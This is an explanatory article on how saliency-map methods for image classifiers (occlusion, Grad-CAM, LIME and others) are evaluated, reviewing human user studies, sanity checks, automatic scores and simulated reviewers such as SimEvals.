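# Evaluating visual explanation methods with simulated human reviewers

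## What visual explanations are and what it means to evaluate them

A visual explanation method shows, usually on the image itself, what an image classifier's output depended on. Most methods produce a saliency map (also called a heatmap or attribution map), an overlay that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the output. Researchers hope that a doctor or an engineer can use the map to tell whether the classifier reached its answer for a good reason. They have to test whether people can do this with a given method, but testing on people is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore built simulated reviewers, programs that stand in for a person who would judge or use an explanation.

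### From an image to a saliency map

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image and returns a list of probabilities, one for each category in its training data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The three highest probabilities were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The list doesn't show what in the photograph produced the 0.32.

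A saliency map explains a classifier's output for one category at a time. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) define a saliency map method as one that takes an image $x$, a class $c$ and a classifier $f$, and returns a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, the same size as the image. Each number is the importance of the corresponding pixel to $f$'s classification of $x$ as $c$. The maps for "Labrador" and "electric guitar" should therefore differ, even for the same photograph.

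Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. One of their images showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball".

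In this example with invented numbers, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog and a ball a probability of 0.90 for "dog". The procedure divides the photograph into nine squares and reruns the classifier with one square covered at a time. Each cell below shows the new probability, followed by the drop from 0.90, which is that square's importance score.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
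| Top | 0.88 (score 0.02) | 0.60 (score 0.30) | 0.89 (score 0.01) |
| Centre | 0.85 (score 0.05) | 0.30 (score 0.60) | 0.80 (score 0.10) |
| Bottom | 0.90 (score 0.00) | 0.75 (score 0.15) | 0.92 (score −0.02) |

The dog's face is in the central square. The ball is in the bottom-right square, and covering it makes "dog" slightly more probable, so that square gets a negative score. Colouring the squares by score and laying the colours over the photograph produces a saliency map. In practice, the squares are smaller and the classifier runs once for every position.

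Covering one place at a time can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If either ear is enough for the classifier to answer "dog", hiding one ear changes almost nothing, so both ears get low scores. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead hides random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by the average probability over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible.

Other methods use the classifier's internals. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, which is how much the score would move if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, applies the same idea deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that each record where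 in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages it into a single weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds the feature maps together with those weights, and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it requires far less computation than occlusion. However, the map is coarse: in the networks of 2016 it had 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretched to the size of the image.

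LIME, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and records the classifier's probability each time. It then fits a simple linear model with one weight per superpixel, counting the trials closest to the original image most heavily. The superpixels with the largest positive weights are the explanation. For the guitar photograph, LIME's map for "electric guitar" picked out the fretboard, which makes the mistake seem understandable. However, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of superpixels could explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

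These methods give different maps for the same decision. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of regions and 0 no relation. The earlier methods they tried correlated less with occlusion. Deciding which map to believe requires knowing what makes a map good.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

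The "quality" of a visual explanation can mean three different properties. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task.

Chest X-rays are a good example of how they can differ. Technicians mark the patient's left or right side on the film with a metal token or printed letters, and the style of the marker varies between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used films from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the films from these two sources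 by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with a score of 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH films, and heatmaps highlighted the metal token as one of its strongest cues.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the marker, and we have two saliency maps of the same decision. One highlights the marker in the corner of the film, which is faithful to the classifier but would seem absurd to any radiologist. The other highlights a cloudy patch in the lower lung, where a radiologist would look, but it is wrong about the classifier. Which map is useful depends on the task. Someone deciding whether to install the classifier at a different hospital would learn a lot from the marker map, whereas the lung map could lead them to trust a classifier that is about to fail. The marker map is no help to a radiologist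 who has to find the pneumonia in this film, but the lung map might help, by luck, if the patch is real.

Something similar happened with COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of classifier that other groups had recently reported as highly accurate, and found that its saliency maps frequently highlighted the side markers. To test whether the classifier relied on these markers, they swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose on the film that received the marker typical of positive cases and fell on the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The maps were therefore faithful on this point, but the researchers had to alter the images to establish that.

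Agreement with human opinion therefore cannot be used as a measure of faithfulness. A popular way to score saliency maps is to check whether they fall inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if, for example, a classifier recognizes a car because of the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score.

Testing whether an explanation is useful requires a person, a task and a comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the LIME maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The first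 round served as a no-explanation baseline, without which the second-round results would be hard to interpret. One weakness is that the same students answered twice in a fixed order, so some may have spotted the snow on a second look, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 12 to 25.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

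At the level they call functionally grounded, no people take part, and a formula serves as a proxy for explanation quality. The deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues are at this level, and both aim to measure faithfulness. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks most important, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is right about what the classifier used, the probability should drop sharply early on. The score is the area under the probability curve, and lower is better. This table again uses invented numbers for the nine-square photograph, with the occlusion map in the upper row and a map that ranks the squares in reverse order in the lower row.

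| Squares covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Least important first | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With the width of the graph set to 1, the areas are about 0.12 and 0.71. Insertion instead starts from an image with its content removed and restores the most important pixels first. A larger area is better here, because a good map should raise the probability quickly.

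The results of both tests depend on how pixels are removed. If an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain grey canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, to avoid hard edges. For deletion they use a flat colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pinpoint a few regions, while insertion favours maps that spread out, so a method can rank high on one test and low on the other. The paper, whose own method leads on deletion, recommends that test on the ground that the altered images stay closer to the original.

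At the human-grounded level, people, usually without special expertise, do a simplified task. They might see two explanations and choose the better one, which measures something close to plausibility. Or they might use an input and an explanation to predict what the classifier will output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen explanations can make these predictions. If participants predict the output for 75% of new images after studying saliency maps, and a comparable group without maps manages 70%, the maps have added five percentage points. A person who has understood the hospital marker would predict the pneumonia classifier's outputs very well, including its mistakes.

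What such a score means depends on the experiment's design. Some experiments show the explanation during the final test, while others show it only during a practice phase. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the second design forces participants to learn the rule behind the classifier's decisions. It also criticises one earlier study for revealing the correct labels during practice and for always running the round without explanations before the round with them.

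At the application-grounded level, experts do all or part of the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as the strongest evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. They suggest a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. They also hold that a formula is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. Visual explanation research has often skipped that validation, and *Sparks of Explainability* reports that no faithfulness score it examined predicted when a map would be useful in practice.

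### The cost of asking people, and the programs that replace them

Only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations involve human subjects, according to figures cited in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies. This is partly because researchers have to design the experiment, get ethics board approval, and recruit and pay participants. The pay can be modest when participants don't need special expertise. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which tested explanations of answers about images, lists $1,561 for its main study on the recruitment site Prolific and $1,116 for a supplementary one. Radiologists, however, are scarce and their time is expensive.

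The larger problem is the number of combinations to test. Every explanation method has settings, every classifier yields different maps, and each combination needs many images and several opinions per image. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) compared 20 methods on seven network types, with six questions and five ratings for each question. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 participants, or roughly 26,000 each. A new method would need another round of ratings. Most groups cannot work at this scale. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) observe that a typical study tests a handful of methods, often chosen because they are well known, at their default settings.

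Four kinds of simulated reviewer offer a way to try more. A trained agent, such as the SimEvals of Chen and colleagues, learns to answer the questions in a user study from the same material participants would see. A cognitive model, such as that of Yang and colleagues, uses a psychological theory to calculate what a person will conclude from a saliency map. A rating predictor, such as that of Kazmierczak and colleagues, learns from people's past ratings of explanations to predict new ones. A vision-language model (VLM) is a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. It can grade a saliency map when prompted, as in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses a scale from 0 to 5.

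Used in these ways, the four do not check faithfulness. That still requires a test on the classifier itself, such as deletion or swapping markers. A rating predictor that perfectly captured radiologists' opinions would score the lung map above the marker map, because radiologists would too.

| Simulated reviewer | Question it can address | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | Does the explanation contain the information that the task requires? | A precondition of usefulness |
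| Cognitive model | What will a person who sees this map expect the classifier's output to be? | Simulatability |
| Rating predictor | How would people like the original raters score this explanation? | Plausibility, and other rated qualities such as clarity |
| VLM as grader | Does the map cover what a person would expect it to cover? | Plausibility |

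## Why image explanations are hard to judge

Anyone who builds a simulated reviewer has to choose which human behaviour it should imitate. The choice is hard because people accept some explanation maps that have little to do with the classifier and get no benefit from some accurate ones. Their answers also change with the task and with how the map is drawn.

### Maps that barely depend on the classifier

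A saliency map of a dog photograph often traces the dog's outline, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier used the dog. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, also traces the outline, without using a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the classifier.

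The parameter randomization test starts with a trained network and a map of one of its decisions. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recompute the map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise dogs, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change. The occlusion map in the nine-square example would probably pass, because a randomized classifier should not be especially sensitive to the dog's face.

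The label randomization test changes the training data instead. The researchers shuffle the labels, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "teapot", and train a second network until it has memorised the shuffled labels. They then compare the two networks' maps of the same image. The second network has learned nothing general about dogs, so its maps should differ from the first network's.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but Guided Backpropagation did not. It works backwards through the network as plain gradients do, but discards negative signals at each layer. This produces crisp pictures that look like line drawings, and they stayed almost the same when the researchers randomized the network's higher layers.

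Later work has questioned how much the tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results come from the images and tasks rather than from the methods. If every test image shows a white digit on a black background, even a random network can respond only to the digit, so an accurate map of that network would highlight the digit too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that uninformative, noisy maps score well on the parameter test because they change a lot. They also found that randomizing from the output backwards preserves the strongest signals from the lower layers, which limits how much even an accurate map should change. They concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

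Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that failing such a test still reveals a problem, but passing it is not enough to justify full trust. Neither a person nor a simulated reviewer can run either test with only the finished map.

### Where, but not what

Even a faithful map shows only which parts of an image influenced the classifier. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that suggests how much this matters. They recruited 1,150 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, removed those who failed the screening, and analysed responses from about 240 people for each of three tasks.

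Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw saliency maps while they studied, and others saw none. Nobody saw a map during the tests, because a map can reveal the answer. A control group studied maps computed from the image alone, without the classifier. Each participant was in only one condition, which avoids the fixed-order problem in the original husky and wolf study.

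The first task used a classifier similar to the one in that study, which told wolves from huskies by the background. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help. In the second task, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network often confused the two species, and again half of the predictions shown were wrong.

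The researchers measured usefulness by dividing a group's accuracy by that of the group without maps. After the first wolf session, the Grad-CAM group correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers and the group without maps predicted 55.7%, a ratio of 1.39. The table below gives the score over all three sessions, where 1 means no benefit. Three of the methods are variants of the plain gradient. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

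| Map shown during practice | Wolf or husky | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no classifier involved) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit for the wolves, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave one for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

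Snow and grass look different, so knowing that the classifier used the background is enough. For two similar foxes, a map that highlights the head of each shows little of what separates them. Colin and colleagues considered whether the fox maps might have been less faithful or more cluttered than the rest, but neither explained the failure. Using a standard measure of how alike two image patches look to people, they then found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The study had only three tasks, and something else about the foxes could be responsible, but the explanation fits what other researchers have found. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Several combined maps with information about what the classifier had responded to, such as similar images from the dataset, and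 in all of these people did better with the combination than with ordinary maps.

### When maps help people

Of the 68 studies Müller reviewed, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported that the maps made people perform worse. The counts overlap because some studies reported different effects in different conditions. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, so the counts are less informative than the circumstances in which maps helped.

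Maps are most useful for revealing that a classifier relies on the wrong thing, such as the snow behind the wolves. They also help people learn to tell similar categories apart when used as feedback during training. They rarely help people classify images themselves, and clinicians usually gain nothing from them. Two studies reported a benefit for classifying everyday objects, but they compared maps with baselines that are easy to beat, random guessing in one and randomly chosen parts of the image in the other.

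Whether a map helps also depends on whether the classifier is right. Maps help people judge the classifier mainly when its prediction is wrong, since the highlighted region can expose the mistake. But if the task is to judge the image itself, maps help only when the classifier is right, because a map of a wrong decision can draw attention to the wrong part of the image. Maps can also make people more likely to follow a classifier's wrong advice, which is called over-reliance.

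In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) examined how people predict a classifier's mistakes. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each answer, participants studied 12 similar images with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images, but never for the photograph they were asked about. The group with maps was right 60.7% of the time and the group without them 55.1%, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045).

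Participants' accuracy depended much more on what the network had done. Across both groups, they were right on 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, perhaps because they projected their own reasoning onto it, but it was correct in only 42.9%. The maps were also least informative for the missed animals, where participants most needed help. A map for "horse" highlights evidence for a horse, so when the network misses the horse, the map is nearly blank and can't show which evidence was lacking.

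The network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants using the maps did worse, at 60.7%, though they had no way of knowing that "yes" was right so often.

The maps did affect what people noticed. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked which features the network was sensitive to, parts of the animal such as legs or fur made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without them. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as background and colour. It is hard to predict the network's output from a list of features, because the maps don't show how much the score would fall if a horse's legs were out of view.

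Perhaps the maps in these experiments were just not good enough. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this by adding an "oracle" map, which they drew by simple rules to make the answer as obvious as possible. Their 43 participants all had some experience of machine learning and did two tasks:

- In model selection, they compared two networks for detecting trains and buses. The researchers had trained one of them properly and the other on mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. For each of 12 photographs, participants chose the network that was more likely to be right.
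- In counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether a network would change its answer after the researchers blurred a rectangle with 60% of the image's width and height.

One group had no maps. The other six had SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle maps, either during practice only or during both practice and test.

| Maps | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
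| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that maps are useless, because with only about six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit. The oracle result is more informative. In the model selection task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always revealed the answer, yet people who had them throughout still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy goes up to only about 85%. Participants interpreted the oracle maps in widely varying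 ways, even though Im and colleagues had drawn them using just a few rules.

Maps may also distract people from simple patterns. In the blurring task, when the network answered "no" for an image, it still answered "no" after blurring. In written comments, 83.3% of participants without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. The 83.3% figure comes from only about six people, so a larger study is needed to confirm it.

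### How the drawing changes the judgement

Saliency methods produce numbers, and someone has to decide how to turn them into a picture. If the software colours only the squares in the nine-square occlusion map that score above 0.25, the viewer sees two squares, including the one with the dog's face. With a threshold of 0.08, the viewer sees four, nearly half of the photograph. The first picture looks precise and the second looks vague, even though both are made from the same scores.

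Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured such effects with 90 participants in three equal groups. One group saw the maps as masks showing only the pixels above a threshold, another as contour lines, and the third as heatmaps with continuous colours. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map, with different thresholds or value ranges, and picked every version they thought captured the object in the photograph. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because people disagree little about a perfect or very poor fit.

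When the fit was poor, the type of drawing made little difference. As the fit improved, the number of versions that people accepted rose almost twice as fast with contours and heatmaps as with masks. This is probably because viewers can discount the faint regions of a heatmap, whereas a mask gives every visible pixel the same weight. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmap versions, while another accepted only three of the nine masks. People also accepted more versions of maps that spilled over the edge of the object (3.59 on average) than of maps that covered only part of it (2.41).

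Participants were judging plausibility, because they compared the map with the object and not with anything in the classifier. If another study finds that people dislike a method, the cause may be its default threshold rather than the method itself.

There is less evidence about colour. Zhao and colleagues used the same colour scheme throughout. In one study in Müller's review, radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with ordinary heatmaps than with a red and blue code for whether a fracture was present. However, the colouring made a difference only for the less experienced radiologists. Another study found no difference between heatmaps and maps that blur the unimportant regions.

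### Automatic scores disagree with people and with each other

Colin and colleagues compared their usefulness results with the deletion test, an automatic score that is attractive because human judgements are so changeable. They found at best a weak relationship, and methods that scored better may even have tended to help people less. Some of the methods that helped people least with the wolves and the leaves were among the leaders on deletion.

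*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and automatic scores in a single experiment. The 166 participants, most of them graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one class, each with its saliency map, then estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the maps and the classifier.

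| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside a box around the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

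The ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. Participants performed best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation was significant only for the accuracy estimates. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores, and before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that it would also do best with people. This method had barely reacted to randomized layers in 2018, so a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a method will pass a randomization test. Every participant had maps, so the experiment can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped.

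Kares and colleagues also checked whether classes with better-scoring maps led to better estimates. For deletion and for the share of the map inside the box, they did in two of the three groups. Other scores showed the opposite pattern. With LIME, for example, classes with better insertion scores had worse estimates. None of these results is very reliable, because there were only 12 classes and they differ in many ways besides their maps.

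Another way to compare people with machines is to give both the same task. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, took 60 photographs and hid all but the 5% of each that a map ranked most important. Participants read a word, such as "lighthouse", and decided whether the visible fragment matched it. Two of the four kinds of map came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole segments of an image instead of single pixels. The other two came from the eye movements of people in an earlier study and from outlines they had drawn around the most relevant area.

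In the second experiment, with 24 participants, the wrong words were always close alternatives, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

XRAI beat Grad-CAM on lighthouses and windmills, where Grad-CAM tended to reveal the bottom of the building and hide the more distinctive top. Grad-CAM did better on offices and dining rooms. It showed the dishes on the dining table, while XRAI often picked out chair seats, table legs or dark computer screens. Ratings followed the same pattern. A study that used only photographs of objects would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about which method is better from one that used only indoor scenes.

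The researchers then gave the same fragments to the network whose decisions the two methods explained. The network's results largely matched people's on which method worked for which kind of photograph, but differed strikingly on the fragments that came from other people. So a network's performance in classifying from the highlighted region can predict human performance reasonably well for one kind of map and badly for another.

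The automatic scores may also be inconsistent. Fresz and colleagues borrowed the concept of reliability from psychological testing, where a reliable test is one that gives stable results. A test must be reliable to be valid, although a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. They arranged photographs in mosaics of four, two from a target class and two from other classes, and asked for an importance map of the target class. Positive importance should fall on the target photographs and negative importance on the others.

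Suppose a map for "cat" places 80 units of positive importance on the cats, and 20 positive and 5 negative units on the cars. Its precision, the share of positive importance that falls on the cats, is 80/100 = 0.80. Its specificity, the share of the importance on the cars that is negative, is 5/25 = 0.20. The map therefore scores well on precision but poorly on specificity. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, had a similar result. Its precision was high, but its specificity was near zero because it produced hardly any negative values.

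To measure reliability, the researchers checked whether different mosaics ranked the methods in the same order, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, agreement for the precision score reached 0.71 with a 50-layer network. With an 11-layer network, it stayed below 0.6 on every dataset. Each score was therefore fairly consistent, at least for the larger network. But different scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. A method could also get a perfect score without explaining anything, by marking a single pixel in the right photograph.

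### Human results that a simulated reviewer should reproduce

A designer should start with human results that are reasonably large and include a no-explanation baseline. The wolf, leaf and fox tasks are the best candidates. A simulated reviewer should gain a lot from Grad-CAM maps of the wolves, a little from maps of the leaves and nothing from maps of the foxes. If it gains from the fox maps, it is probably using details that people can't see or don't use. The control maps should give it no advantage in any task, since they contain no information about the classifier.

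The simulated reviewer should also make the mistakes that people make. In the cat and horse experiment, people were good at predicting the network's successes and worse than chance at predicting its failures. A program with the same overall accuracy but evenly spread errors would be a poor substitute for them. A program trained on the network's real outputs in the same proportions may learn that "yes" is usually correct and reach 71% accuracy without using the maps. Reporting accuracy separately for correct detections, false alarms and missed animals would reveal this.

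The oracle maps test whether a simulated reviewer is more skilled than people. With enough practice examples, a program could learn the rule behind the maps and answer every model selection question correctly, whereas people averaged 75.6%. The groups of people were too small to make that figure an exact target. Still, a score of 100% would show only that the map contains the information, and the designer would need separate evidence that people can extract it.

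Simulated reviewers that rate maps need different targets. They should receive the picture exactly as people saw it, with the same threshold and colours. Their ratings should rise faster for heatmaps than for masks as the fit to the object improves, and should drop less when a map spills over the object than when it covers too little. A reviewer that perfectly imitated the satisfaction ratings in the study by Kares and colleagues would rate Grad-CAM and LIME equally, even though people performed better with Grad-CAM. A designer who wants to predict performance therefore has to validate the reviewer against performance data.

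The reversal between Grad-CAM and XRAI is a useful first test for a simulated reviewer, a program that classifies images from the highlighted regions. The fragments based on people's eye movements and drawings are a harder test, because the network and the human participants disagreed about them. A simulated reviewer built on a similar network could pass the first test and fail the second.

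## Training an agent to do the reviewer's task

Researchers can train one agent to do the participants' task with the explanations and another to do it without them. If the first does no better, the explanations probably contain little that helps with the task, and the researchers can drop that explanation method before paying anyone to test it. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure, called SimEvals, in 2022.

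### How SimEvals works

One of their tasks is about furniture prices. A participant sees the height, length and price of an item and has to decide whether the price would go up if the item were longer. A machine learning model sets the prices, and some participants also see a score for how important each measurement was to the model's price. To find out which kind of score is worth testing on people, the researchers do four things:

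1. They choose the use case and define its correct answers. Here the answer is "yes" if the model's price rises with length at that point, which they can calculate.
2. They build observations. Each one contains what a participant would see on one screen (the height, length, price and any importance scores), together with the correct answer.
3. They train one agent for each explanation method, and one for the no-explanation baseline.
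4. They test the agents on new observations and compare their accuracy.

In each pricing model, the price rises with length up to a turning point and then falls, or falls and then rises. If every item came from the same model, an agent could learn where the turning point was and ignore the importance scores. To build the observations, Chen and colleagues therefore trained 10,000 pricing models with different turning points and took one item from each.

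An agent then needs a rule that works for any model, such as "answer yes if LIME's score for length is positive". This rule works because the weight for length in LIME's linear model approximates the slope of the price at that point. SHAP, another popular method, is less helpful here because it splits a prediction into one contribution per feature. A sofa's length may add a lot to its price even if making the sofa longer would lower the price.

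### Agents and people on the same questions

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people in three use cases. The furniture task tests counterfactual reasoning. In the forward simulation task, the reviewer guesses what a model will predict about someone's income from census data. In the data bug task, the reviewer decides whether the model's training data had a particular fault, in which the average age had replaced the real age for some of the people with high incomes. Each observation in this task covers 1,000 people, because the fault shows up only as a pattern across many of them.

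The tests also included two other kinds of explanation. Anchors gives a rule, such as a range of ages, and the prediction almost always stays the same for inputs that satisfy it. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate effect for each feature, so these effects serve as the explanation.

| Use case | Information shown | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
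| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The human figures for forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two use cases, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people per row on Mechanical Turk. Each person practised on 15 questions, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback.

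Explanations that gave the agent a large advantage also gave people one. For both agents and people, LIME was the best explanation for the furniture task and the worst for the data bug. A researcher who had run the agents first would have chosen the right method each time. Small differences in the agent's results are less reliable. In the furniture task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

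The agent's 100% accuracy at forward simulation with LIME is less impressive than it looks, because the display in that study included the prediction of LIME's own linear model, which nearly reveals the answer. When the agent saw only the feature weights, its accuracy dropped to 96.3%, still well above the baseline.

Agents were far more accurate than people in every row, so their scores can't be used to predict human accuracy. The agents' extra practice explains only part of the gap. In the furniture task, the agent with LIME reached 92.9% after four training observations. People with LIME averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, because many worked out how to use LIME's scores and others never did.

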